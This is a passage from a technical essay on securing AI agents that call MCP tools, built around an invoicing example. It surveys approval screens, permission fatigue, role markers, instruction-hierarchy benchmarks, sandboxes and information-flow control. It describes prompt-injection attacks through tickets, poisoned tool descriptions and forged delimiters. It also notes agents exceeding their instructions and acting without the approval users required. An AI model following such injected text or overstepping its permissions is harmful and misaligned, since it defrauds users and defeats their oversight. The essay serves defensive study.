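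Like a billing program written by hand, generated code can keep hostile text in the tickets away from the model if it prints only the total hours. A poisoned tool description still reaches the model as a comment. Anthropic also warns that results may contain code, which is dangerous if the program or its environment runs it. Even so, making remote tools look local can expose an agent to them less than ordinary tool calls do.

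### Rewriting the invoice program

A model asked to bill Harlow might write this Python program. The function `find_rate`, which extracts the hourly rate from the contract, is not shown:

```python
async def call(tool, args):
    while True:
        try:
            return await tool(args)
        except TimeoutError:
            pass                      # try again

contract = await call(read_file, {"path": "harlow.txt"})
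tickets = json.loads(await call(search_tickets, {"query": "Harlow Ltd"}))
amount = find_rate(contract) * sum(t["hours"] for t in tickets)
await call(send_invoice, {"customer": "Harlow Ltd", "amount_eur": amount})
print("Invoice sent")
```

A time-out on `send_invoice` could lead the program to bill Harlow twice and still report success, as with the batch of 200 invoices. This could happen if the program handles all three tools' failures the same way, which seems natural because the tools look alike.

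In Anthropic's system, a call raises a `TimeoutError` in the program if the developer's application does not supply a result within about four minutes, although the tool may still be running. According to the documentation, Claude then "typically retries the call". When Anthropic launched the feature, it suggested enabling it for operations that are safe to retry, which would rule out `send_invoice`. But the developer has to know this and configure the tool accordingly.

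The host could instead generate declarations that separate the two kinds of tool. In this TypeScript version, a remote call must name the operator and carry a deadline and a request identifier, and its result has three possible forms:

```typescript
type Outcome<T> =
  | { kind: "done"; value: T }
  | { kind: "not_done"; reason: string }
  | { kind: "unknown"; requestId: string };

type RemoteTool<Operator extends string, Args, Result> = (
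  operator: Operator,
  args: Args,
  options: { deadlineMs: number; requestId: string },
) => Promise<Outcome<Result>>;

declare function readFile(path: string): Promise<string>;

declare const sendInvoice: RemoteTool<
  "billing.example",
  { customer: string; amountEur: number },
  { invoiceId: string }
>;
```

The last part of the program then becomes:

```typescript
const outcome = await sendInvoice(
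  "billing.example",
  { customer: "Harlow Ltd", amountEur: amount },
  { deadlineMs: 30_000, requestId: "harlow-support-2026-11" },
);

switch (outcome.kind) {
  case "done":
    console.log(`Sent invoice ${outcome.value.invoiceId}`);
    break;
  case "not_done":
    console.log(`Not sent: ${outcome.reason}`);
    break;
  case "unknown":
    console.log(`Unconfirmed: check ${outcome.requestId} before retrying`);
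}
```

TypeScript's checker rejects the program if it leaves out the operator, the deadline or the identifier, or if it reads the invoice number before checking that the call succeeded. The old retry helper no longer works, because a lost reply now produces a value instead of an exception. The identifier comes from the customer, the work and the month, so a model that starts again with a new program has a good chance of producing the same one.

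Unlike the designs from Java to Cap'n Proto, this one marks who operates a tool as well as whether the call is remote. The host should take the operator's name from its own configuration rather than from the server's description. Either mark can appear without the other. For example, a declaration for `search_tickets` could name the package's publisher without requiring a request identifier, because the tool runs on the laptop and repeating a search changes nothing.

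The types have limits. A program can ignore the outcome and print "Invoice sent", just as a Java programmer can leave a catch block empty. The host must also run the type checker before running the program, because JavaScript doesn't enforce types when it runs. The identifier prevents duplicates only if the billing company checks for it. Because MCP has no standard way for a server to report that it did nothing, the host would have to classify many errors as "unknown", including some where a retry would have been safe.

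The deadline would also have to fit within limits that the program does not control. Anthropic's *What is MCP?* gives a time limit of 300 seconds for MCP tools in Claude's web and desktop applications, and Claude Code has a setting for the limit. Each limit applies to the whole host, so a quick search and a slow payment get the same one.

### Command-line tools for local work

Some developers distinguish local from remote calls without new types, by giving agents command-line programs for local work and MCP tools for remote services. Willison (2025), in a note on *Code execution with MCP*, reported that he had stopped using MCP with coding agents because command-line utilities and code libraries worked better. If a team kept strictly to such a split, the form of a call would show whether the work is local or remote.

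Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* (April 2026) recommends different interfaces for different environments, for practical reasons. It predicts that mature services will offer a direct programming interface as the foundation, a command-line tool "for local-first environments" and an MCP server for agents in the cloud. A command-line tool is light and uses existing software, but it needs a shell and a file system, and it usually keeps its credentials in a file on disk. A remote MCP server works with any compatible agent and has a standard way to log in. The guidance does not present this split as a way to warn about failure or trust.

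It also sorts tools by where the agent runs, which may have little to do with where the work happens. The billing company could offer a command-line program:

```text
billing send-invoice --customer "Harlow Ltd" --amount-eur 1200
```

The program runs on the laptop, but it still has to contact the company, so a lost reply leaves the same doubt about the invoice. An MCP server, by contrast, may run on the laptop and never use the network, as the ticket package does. MCP reliably means remote only on some platforms. The connector in Anthropic's programming interface, for example, accepts only servers that are publicly reachable over the web.

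The split is also a poor guide to trust. A stranger's command-line program normally has the same access to the laptop as the ticket package. Carey notes that the shell such a program needs has a much larger attack surface than a sandbox for generated code. Carey also mentions agents such as OpenClaw that convert MCP servers into command-line tools to save tokens. Even a team that had kept the two forms separate would lose the distinction by using such an agent.

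### Do models write better code when calls are marked?

None of the evaluations that accompany these designs compared marked remote calls with unmarked ones or counted duplicate actions after a lost reply. Anthropic measured tokens, cost and accuracy, and AIMultiple's main findings concern tokens. Varda and Pai reported that agents could handle more tools, and more complex ones, when the tools were presented as TypeScript functions, but they gave no figures.

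Anthropic found that adding sample calls to tool definitions raised accuracy from 72% to 90% on calls with complicated arguments, which suggests that the details of a definition matter. A model that picks up a date format from an example might also pick up the need for a deadline. But filling in a field correctly is easier than deciding what to do when a call may or may not have sent an invoice. Varda and Pai's explanation suggests a risk, since the code that models learned from presumably includes many careless retries and empty catch blocks.

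A fairly simple experiment could test this directly. An experimenter would give a model the same billing tasks with plain declarations and with marked ones, let the server carry out each request, and withhold some of its replies. The experimenter would then count duplicate invoices, false reports of success and unfinished tasks. A third set of trials should use the plain declarations plus one sentence in the tool's description explaining that a time-out leaves the outcome unknown. If that sentence worked as well as the marked declarations, hosts could warn models about lost replies without redesigning the interface.

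## Can users and models see the boundary?

Marked declarations show the boundary only to whoever writes or reads the program. More often, the model writes each call and the user may have to approve it, so both need to know that a call to `send_invoice` goes to another company. The user can learn this from the host's screen, and the model from its context.

### What hosts show their users

Model Context Protocol recommends that hosts make clear which tools the model can use, indicate when the model calls one, show the arguments before sending them, and ask the user to confirm sensitive operations. A host can ignore these recommendations and still comply, because the protocol "does not mandate any specific user interaction model". None of the recommendations covers where a tool runs or who operates it.

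In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) compared four popular hosts: the coding tools Cursor, Windsurf and Cline, and Claude's desktop application. After installation, each host listed the user's servers. Some lists gave only a server's name, its connection status and a switch, while others added every tool with its description and parameters. By default, the hosts asked the user to confirm each call, but they also offered a mode that ran tools automatically. When a host restarted or the user changed its settings, it loaded the servers' current tool descriptions without validating them.

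All the hosts except Cline hid a call's arguments and result by default and displayed a short summary written by a model. Li and Gao tested an attack in which a malicious server's tool description told the model to change the recipient of any email sent through a different, legitimate server. The attack worked in most of their trials with Cursor, Windsurf and Cline. When the arguments were hidden, the user could see that the email had been sent but not that it had gone to the attacker.

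Even a visible server name was not always reliable. If two servers offered a tool with the same name, Cursor added the server's name as a prefix to each tool's name but ignored the prefix when it ran the call. It always used the server listed first in the configuration file, even if the model had chosen the other.

Some of these hosts have changed since. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Claude's chat application let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Claude still created an email draft without asking when "Needs approval" was selected, and the browser's log marked the call as not requiring approval. Users could prevent this only by removing the agent's access to the tool. ChatGPT's ordinary chat asked about every action that had a permission attached. Its agent mode, which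 controlled a remote browser, gave users no way to approve or deny actions.

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that new sessions in most Claude applications would by default use an automated check instead of asking the user about each action. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Cursor had finer controls for its built-in tools, but still offered a choice between allowing an MCP tool once and allowing it always. Neither source reports whether the four hosts still collapse arguments, so that finding is best read as describing 2025.

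### Do people read approval requests?

People were making security decisions in browsers and on phones long before they used agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on those decisions. Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and often did not understand them. The design of a browser warning affected how people responded, but they paid less attention to warnings they had seen many times (habituation).

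Habituation is a reasonable response to a dialog that is almost always harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and reading a request properly takes six seconds. A user would then spend 100 minutes reading for every dangerous request encountered. Most people stop reading well before that and begin dismissing the dialog automatically.

Users of Claude Code approved 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are safe, so an attentive user would also approve nearly all of them, and these figures alone do not show carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work, so they do not approve everything automatically. But someone may reject a plan because they want a different design, which has little to do with security.

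Anthropic's controlled experiment is more informative. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

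Anthropic published these results while arguing for replacing such requests. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, so developers may do better on their own machines. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the drop during sessions, since the testers had as little at stake at the start as at the end.

People describe themselves as more careful than this. Among the 107 software practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most (76.6%) said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A request to send an invoice might not get this extra attention, because its name sounds routine.

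Reading a request does not help users if the request leaves out what the action could do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script may contain any code.

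Clear wording does not solve the problem either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Every permission request described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Participants who had to decide on every action still approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones. Some of these approvals may have been deliberate, since a person might be glad of $12 travel insurance they had not asked for. But 35.3% of these participants also let the assistant read private messages that the task did not require.

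### Asking only when a call crosses a boundary

If frequent permission requests cause habituation, a host could ask only when a call goes beyond what the user has allowed. ConLeash, a system Li, Khabra and colleagues built for MCP hosts, classifies each call by what it reads, where it sends data, how sensitive the data is and what effects the call has. The call goes ahead if an earlier permission covers all four. Otherwise, the user can choose between narrower and broader permissions, and the choice becomes a rule for later calls. For example, a user who lets an agent email a brochure can limit the permission to certain files and recipients.

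Suppose the billing agent makes three calls to invoice each of 20 customers. A host that prompts the user for approval of every call would interrupt them 60 times. A host that prompts at boundaries could do so once for reading the contracts folder, once for searching the tickets, and once for each of the 20 invoices. If it presented the invoices as one list for approval, the user would make three decisions and would see a €9,000 bill for Northgate beside the others.

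In 984 recorded sequences of tool calls, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless calls through without asking the user and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded the user's permission. In 50 real sessions, it detected 278 of 291 boundary crossings. Fifteen of the 16 people in a user study preferred it to the usual choice between allowing a tool once and always. These tests assumed that servers were honest, so they do not show how well ConLeash would classify calls to a server that misdescribed its tools.

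Catching a crossing only produces a question, though, and the user can still give the wrong answer. Yan's experiment included two ways of asking less often:

| Who decided what to ask about | Requests per person | Unrequested actions approved when asked | Unrequested actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the assistant asked about all 18 actions | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| A model, which flagged some actions | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
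| The participant, who set rules beforehand | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

Participants who received fewer requests were no more careful with them. The third group could have banned whole categories of action, such as deleting things, but chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and then approved 66.8% of the assistant's requests. That rate may be high partly because participants who had banned a category never received requests for it, but the group also blocked the smallest share of actions overall. All three groups reported feeling in control.

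A session of about 11 minutes is too short to test fatigue that builds up over months, so asking less often may help more in daily use. But Anthropic's experiment suggests that the benefit is limited, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, when habituation should have been weakest. A host that rarely asks therefore still has to give people a reason to refuse.

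### An approval screen for `send_invoice`

Most hosts could already build a more informative screen from what they know:

```text
Send this invoice?

  Customer           Harlow Ltd
  Amount             €1,200

  Goes to            The billing company (billing.example),
                     on its own server
  Data leaving       The customer's name and the amount
  Cannot be undone   You cannot recall the invoice once it goes out

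  Before this call, the agent read 1 contract and
  9 support tickets that people outside your business wrote.

  [ Send once ]      [ Don't send ]
```

The host should copy the customer and the amount from the call, because a model's summary could omit or change them. The company's name should come from the host's configuration. The host's maker or the user's employer would have to write the warning that the action cannot be undone, because it needs a source other than the server's own tool annotations. The host could show this warning by default for tools that nobody has reviewed. The line about the tickets comes from the host's log. If the server has changed the tool's description since the user approved it, the host could show the old and new wording above everything else.

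The screen deliberately has no button for always allowing the tool. A second invoice to Harlow during the same task is more likely to be a duplicate than a new bill, so the host should ask again.

A user who read the first two lines would catch a €9,000 invoice to Northgate. If a ticket had persuaded the model to halve Harlow's bill, the user would have to remember that €600 was too low, although the line about outsiders' tickets gives them a reason to check. The user would probably not notice from the screen the theft in which Northgate learns Harlow's rate from the amount of its own invoice, because the data leaving the laptop would be a name and €100, which looks like any other bill.

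Nobody has tested this design. Yan's participants saw much of the same information in plain language and still approved many actions they had not requested, so a host should not rely on the screen alone for large payments.

### Handing approval to another model

Anthropic has responded to approval fatigue with auto mode, now the default in Claude Code. In this mode, a classifier model reviews each action before the agent carries it out and makes most of the approval decisions. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers rejected only six that it had allowed.

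A user or company can set the classifier's trust boundary by listing the web domains, storage and internal services that count as inside, and everything else counts as external. At launch, only the code repository the user was working in counted as inside. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' results, so an instruction hidden in a support ticket does not reach it directly.

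In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. It could similarly misread "Bill Harlow for last month" as consent to whatever amount the agent had worked out.

Auto mode removes most interruptions, but users also see fewer of the calls that leave their machine. The agent's model then has to detect more often that text came from someone else.

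### Marking origin in the model's context

A host can mark where text came from in several ways. The most common is to give each message a role, such as system for the developer's instructions, user for the person's requests and tool for tool results. Special markers separate the roles, and only the host or the model's provider should be able to write them. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) lists the usual order of priority, from highest to lowest, as system instructions, user instructions, conversation history and tool results.

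Roles are too coarse to show the boundaries between tools. A contract from `read_file`, a stranger's ticket from `search_tickets` and the billing company's reply all have the tool role. The host can add detail with delimiters, which mark where a piece of outside text begins and ends, and with a label that gives its source:

```text
[Result from search_tickets. Customers wrote this text.]
The export button has stopped working since Tuesday...
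[End of result]
```

An attacker can write a false end marker inside the ticket so that the text after it appears to come from the host. The host can make this harder by using markers that are hard to guess or by removing copies of them from the ticket. It can also reserve warnings for text that looks suspicious. Claude Code runs a separate check on tool results and, if it detects a likely injection, tells the model to treat the content as suspect and return to the user's request.

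Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source. The model sees conflicts between messages with different roles and receives a reward for following the one with higher priority. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) reports results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on tasks in which tool results conflicted with higher-priority instructions. The model handled 4.4% of these tasks correctly when it answered directly and 26.6% when it reasoned first. A prompt explaining the order of priority raised this to 33.3%, and training raised it to 38.7%. The training examples included only system and user messages, so the model applied some of what it had learned to a new role, but it still got most of the conflicts wrong.

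### Do models heed the marks?

Larger and newer models do much better, though they vary widely. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations on conflicts between the user's request and text in a tool's result. A model passed if it did not follow the tool's text. The researchers also varied the system prompt, which gave no warning about tool results, a short one or a detailed one:

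| Model | No warning | Short warning | Detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT 5.4 | 93.7% | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 31.0% | 63.7% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.6% | 32.4% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 5.4% | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| Average of all 32 | 63.4% | 69.3% | 76.2% |

A warning greatly changed Grok's results but had no effect on Qwen's, so a host that works with several models cannot assume the same warning will protect them all. The models that least needed a warning were among those that followed it best.

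Models' resistance also depended on what the injected text asked them to do. On average, they resisted 80.3% of attempts to make them disclose information and 77.7% of attempts to trigger unauthorised tool actions, but only 45.4% of attempts to make them misreport what a tool had returned. For the billing agent, this suggests that a ticket asking for an extra invoice may be less dangerous than one that leads the model to misstate the hours.

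*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave eight models conflicting system and user instructions about formatting, wording and style. Some models tended to follow the system message, others tended to follow the user's, and for the rest the role made no difference. Within the Gemma 4 family, the system role had more influence on larger models.

These experiments compared roles, and none of them tested whether a model would treat a tool differently if a label stated that another company ran it. Li and Gao's 2025 study offers weak evidence that it might. They used a malicious tool description to try to make a model misuse another tool, and succeeded in an average of 84% of runs when that tool was built into the host and 60% when it came from a server. They suggested that models are more cautious with server tools. But the built-in and server tools also did different things, and each average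 rests on only five runs per combination of host and model.

### Attackers who adapt

McCauley and colleagues used a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can read about a defence, try many wordings and keep the one that works. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) cites 2025 research in which attackers who adapted this way succeeded nearly every time against models with near-perfect scores on standard tests.

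Ye and colleagues attribute the gap to how models recognise roles. They put identical web text inside the markers for different roles and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from a model's internal activity. Then they placed real users' messages inside the markers for tool results. Across four open models, the classifier gave an average probability of 76–88% that the messages came from a user, and never more than 20% that they came from a tool. If the models had tracked the markers, the classifier should have identified the messages as tool results, so the style of the text had outweighed the markers.

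This confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the success rate was 2% for the injected commands that the classifier rated least similar to a user's and 70% for those it rated most similar. In another experiment, the injected text imitated a model's own reasoning. Rewording the text to remove this resemblance, while keeping its argument, lowered the success rate from 61% to 10%.

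The internal measurements covered only open models of moderate size, and the strongest current models may distinguish roles better. In its July 2026 test, Trajectory Labs also ran Anthropic's latest models without auto mode's screening. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. But Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test didn't measure how well the newer models would resist an attacker who kept adjusting the text to them.

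### Why a label is only advice

When the host labels a ticket as a customer's words, both the label and the ticket become part of the text the model uses to predict its next output. The label makes some outputs less likely but rules none out. The model can still write a call to `send_invoice` for Northgate, and if it does, the host will receive a valid request like any other. By contrast, a TypeScript checker rejects a program that omits a required argument, regardless of the program's comments.

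Better perception of roles would make the advice more effective, but the model would still need judgement, because a text's origin does not determine whether the agent should act on it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* points out that the same email can be an instruction or data, depending on the context. If the user says "deal with Harlow's tickets", the agent should carry out some of the requests in them. One ticket might contain a request for a copy of an old invoice, and another a request for a lower rate. Both would have the same accurate label, so the model would have to work out which request the user would want it to grant.

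If a label made the model ignore every request in a ticket, the model would be unable to deal with the tickets. For some actions, the host can avoid this trade-off by setting a limit outside the model, such as allowing invoices to be sent only to Harlow during this task.

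## Can the boundary be enforced when nobody notices it?

A limit that the host enforces outside the model holds even when a ticket has misled the model and the user has clicked "Send" without reading. Some of these limits isolate a single program, while others track each piece of data through a whole task. Stricter limits stop more attacks but often block legitimate work too.

### Sandboxes and network filters

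A sandbox restricts what a program can reach, whatever its code tries to do. In its May 2026 guidance, the National Security Agency recommends isolating each tool with built-in operating system features, such as AppContainers on Windows and AppArmor or SELinux on Linux. A malicious ticket package confined to its own folder, with no network access, could no longer steal the contract or the billing token, but it could still return a false ticket that the model would read.

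The agency also recommends an outgoing proxy, a program that handles every outside connection and allows only those to listed addresses. A proxy that let Croce and South's weather server contact only its weather service would have stopped the theft of the bank balance. A proxy would not stop Northgate from learning Harlow's rate through an invoice, because that information leaves through the billing company's address, which has to be on the list.

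The guidance gives no figures for attacks prevented or work lost. The main drawback is probably configuration, since someone has to list the folders and addresses each tool needs, and a tool that needs another folder or address will fail until someone adds it.

### Narrow credentials

A sandbox on the laptop has no effect on the billing company's server, where the agent's token determines what it can do. The host can hold a separate token for each server, with only the permissions that server's tools require. In *Where Does MCP Security End?*, Krakauer and Schaad (2026) examined a company's MCP server for file transfers that worked this way. The underlying software assigned the minimum permissions before the login began, and the server reliably rejected expired tokens. Krakauer and Schaad have high confidence in such controls because a developer can test them and an attacker has to find a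 bug to get past them.

Some services do not offer narrow permissions. According to the National Security Agency, many MCP implementations do not even distinguish permission to read from permission to create, change or delete, and the protocol gives the client and server no way to exchange such permissions when they connect.

A token may outlast a task by months, so a host can also narrow the agent's permissions for each task. Progent, a system from 2025, works out from the user's request which tool calls the task needs and refuses the rest. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent and nine other defences. It built on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, travel, banking and messaging tasks while tool results contain injected instructions. AgentDojo's own attacks are fixed, but *AutoDojo* added a model that rewrote the injected text up to six times, using only whether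 each version had worked as feedback.

Against GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the rewritten attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and 7.7% with Progent. Without an attack, Progent reduced the share of tasks that agents completed by at most 7 percentage points. PIGuard, a filter that looks for instructions hidden in text, stopped all the fixed attacks on the same model but let through 28.0% of the rewritten ones. An attacker can get an instruction past the filter by rewording it, but the rewording does not give the agent any new permissions.

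### Gateways that pin definitions

Permissions do not protect against a tool whose description changes after the user has approved it. A company can handle this at a gateway, a program through which all traffic between hosts and tool servers passes. The gateway stores a fingerprint of each definition that someone has approved, and compares it with what the server sends later:

```python
def check_tool(server, tool):
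    if fingerprint(tool) != approved.get((server, tool["name"])):
        block(server, tool)        # until someone reviews the change
```

Changing a single word changes the fingerprint, so this check would have caught the malicious server in the WhatsApp demonstration. But the gateway cannot distinguish harmful changes from improvements, so someone has to review both. The check also misses changes to the server's code that leave the description unchanged, and it keeps accepting a poisoned description that the first reviewer overlooked.

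The National Security Agency advises organisations to keep an internal registry of approved servers and to be wary of tools that appear at run time unless they can verify where the tools came from. It also warns that security proxies designed for MCP are still immature and should be used cautiously with sensitive data. A gateway that handles everyone's tokens would be a valuable target. Krakauer and Schaad report that the file-transfer company built no MCP gateway controls and left them to its customers. Neither the agency nor Krakauer and Schaad measured how many changes a pinning gateway would stop or how much review work it would create.

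### Keeping servers apart

Even if a gateway approves every tool definition, a stranger's ticket can still influence an invoice, because the model reads text from all the servers together. The developers of the file-transfer server ran into this limit when they tried to isolate sessions. Each server had its own namespace, but its text still entered a shared context.

Real isolation therefore requires separate contexts. One agent could use the ticket server and another the billing server, but then the billing agent could not bill for the hours in the tickets. Maloyan and Namiot's complete ban on transfers between servers had the same drawback. The billing agent needs a restricted channel that passes the number of hours but not the customer's prose.

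In 2023, Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern, in which a planning model calls the tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but cannot call tools. The planner refers to the quarantined model's answers by variable name, without reading their contents. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the two best-known systems for information-flow control in agents, CaMeL and FIDES, both use this pattern.

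### Following data through a task

Information-flow control labels every piece of data and checks the labels before each consequential call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft whose labels can record who may have influenced a value and who may read it.

Suppose the user asks the agent to bill Harlow Ltd for last month's support at the rate in `harlow.txt`. Let S(x) be the set of sources that may have influenced x. When a tool or a model produces a result, the result takes on the sources of everything that went into it:

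S(result) = S(data the tool read) ∪ S(argument 1) ∪ S(argument 2) ∪ …

The planner has read only the user's request. Its steps, with the sources of each value on the right, are:

```text
customer = "Harlow Ltd"                        {user}
contract = read_file("harlow.txt")             {user, contract}
tickets  = search_tickets(customer)            {user, tickets}
rate     = quarantined("Rate?", contract)      {user, contract}
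hours    = quarantined("Hours?", tickets)      {user, tickets}
amount   = rate * hours                        {user, contract, tickets}
send_invoice(customer, amount)
```

Before the last step, the host applies a rule that someone has written for this tool:

allow send_invoice(customer, amount) only if S(call) ∪ S(customer) ⊆ {user}

Here S(call) is the set of sources the planner had read when it decided to make the call. Both sets contain only the user, so the invoice goes out.

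Suppose the tickets now include the outsider's demand for €9,000 for Northgate. The planner never reads it. But if the planner carelessly asked the quarantined model whom to bill, and the model answered "Northgate", the sources of `customer` would be {user, tickets}. The host would then stop the call, however convincing the ticket was, because the rule does not depend on the ticket's content.

The variables are essential because, if the planner read the tickets itself, the host could not tell which of the planner's later words the tickets had influenced and would have to label them all as influenced. The rule would then block even the invoice to Harlow. Some researchers hope to trace influence more precisely. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, mentions NeuroTaint, which follows labels through a system's neural components as well as its ordinary code.

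The rule also blocks legitimate requests. If the user says "Bill everyone who asked for emergency support last month", the recipients can come only from the tickets, so the host refuses every invoice, even if all the tickets are genuine. FIDES allows some flexibility by recording how much information a value can carry. A policy may accept a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a short list where it would refuse free text. The quarantined model could then pick names from the user's list of customers. That would exclude an invented company, but if Northgate is a customer, a false ticket could still get it picked.

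The amount is also still exposed. A ticket can overstate the hours, or contain text that makes the quarantined model answer 6 instead of 12. Requiring the amount to come only from the user would prevent this, but then the agent could never bill for hours recorded in tickets.

Reader labels list who may read each value. When the host combines two values, only people allowed to read both may read the result. If only the user, Harlow and the billing company may read the contract, nobody else may read an amount calculated from it. The host would therefore block an invoice to Northgate at Harlow's rate, stopping a theft that a person looking at an approval screen would probably miss. The guarantee covers only data that the agent passes on directly. Someone who can see the sequence of tool calls may still infer something from it. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee impractical.

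### What FIDES stopped and what it cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Injections succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES with its checks switched off. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. Hiding data in variables was therefore unnecessary for stopping these attacks, but it preserved more of the agent's usefulness, as the share of tasks completed without an attack shows:

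| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some of the loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. But most of the failures that Costa and colleagues examined were intentional. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is designed to prevent, so a better model will not remove the conflict.

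Two assumptions made the test easier than real use. Costa and colleagues applied the untrusted label to the data fields that the benchmark's attacks targeted, but an operator has no list of the fields attackers will target. They also assumed that tool descriptions were trustworthy. A poisoned description of `search_tickets` would reach the planner with a trusted label, so FIDES still needs someone to review and pin the tool definitions.

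### CaMeL and the systems that followed

In FIDES, the planner chooses one step at a time. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, the planner writes a program before it receives any tool output. According to *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL then tracks each value's origin and permissions as the program runs, and a quarantined model turns untrusted text into structured values.

A program written before its tools are called can handle their results only if the form of those results is known in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extended CaMeL to teams of agents, found that the tool descriptions in two benchmarks did not specify this form, and had to add it to all of them. An MCP server can supply an output schema, but a host that keeps only each tool's name, description and input schema discards it.

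In Ma and colleagues' comparison, CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. *ToolFence* reports that CaMeL was much slower than defences based on prompts or filters. *ROPE* (2026) presents a lighter alternative. Ma and colleagues explain that it accepts a sensitive argument only if its value traces back to the user. ROPE lowered task completion by at most 7 percentage points. Attacks succeeded no more than 11% of the time, even on tasks where the user had left the choice of action to outside text, as in "do everything on my to-do list". Several researchers worked on both ROPE and AutoDojo, so an independent test would be useful.

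These drawbacks may be hard to justify for some models. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time. DRIFT, another defence in the comparison, reduced the share of tasks that this model completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. An operator who accepts that loss does so for protection against attackers who adapt, or against attacks that nobody has seen yet.

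*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem that grows with the length of a task. Labels only become more restrictive, so an agent that has read one untrusted page may be unable to do anything consequential afterwards. The system can run at an MCP gateway, where it checks each call before it goes out and each result before the model sees it. When it blocks a call, it lists the steps that would make the call acceptable, which may include getting approval for that exact call or reading the untrusted data in a separate branch.

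A branch is a temporary copy of the agent. For Harlow's bill, it would read the tickets and could return only a value in a preset form, such as a whole number of hours between 0 and 200. The host would then discard everything else the branch had read. The branch could still return a wrong number, so the operator has to decide whether to treat the number as trusted. A gateway cannot create branches by itself, because doing so requires control over the model's context.

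Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash:

| Test | Attacks with APPA | Tasks completed with APPA | Same test without effective restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench-Corp, 20 long office tasks | 0 of 600 | 88–90% | 90–92.5% completed, 30–39.5% of attacks succeeded |
| AgentThreatBench, 24 tasks | 0 of 720 | 64.2–76.7% | 40–69.2% of attacks succeeded when the prompt encouraged following embedded instructions |

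On Bench-Corp, protection reduced performance by only a few percentage points, far less than in the FIDES test. But the two benchmarks contain only 44 task designs. Although no attack succeeded, the true success rate could still be almost 7% if each design counts once.

APPA does not solve lost replies. A policy can forbid a second invoice for the same work, but APPA's log records an invoice only when the tool reports success. If that reply is lost, the gateway may allow another invoice. Kravchenko and colleagues recommend idempotency keys or a later check against the company's records.

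There is still little evidence from other groups. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) used 13 tasks and 12 tools to compare defences inside the prompt with checks outside the model, human approval and the tracking of untrusted data. But it tested only two open models with fixed attacks, and its results for approval and tracking come entirely from simulation.

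### When the host's own code is the weak point

All of these checks rely on the program that performs them. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) illustrate the danger with an MCP host that runs an action once the user has approved it. Simplified and rewritten in Python, their example is:

```python
def run_approved(approval, send_to_chat):
    if is_used(approval):
        raise AlreadyUsed
    result = execute(approval.action)
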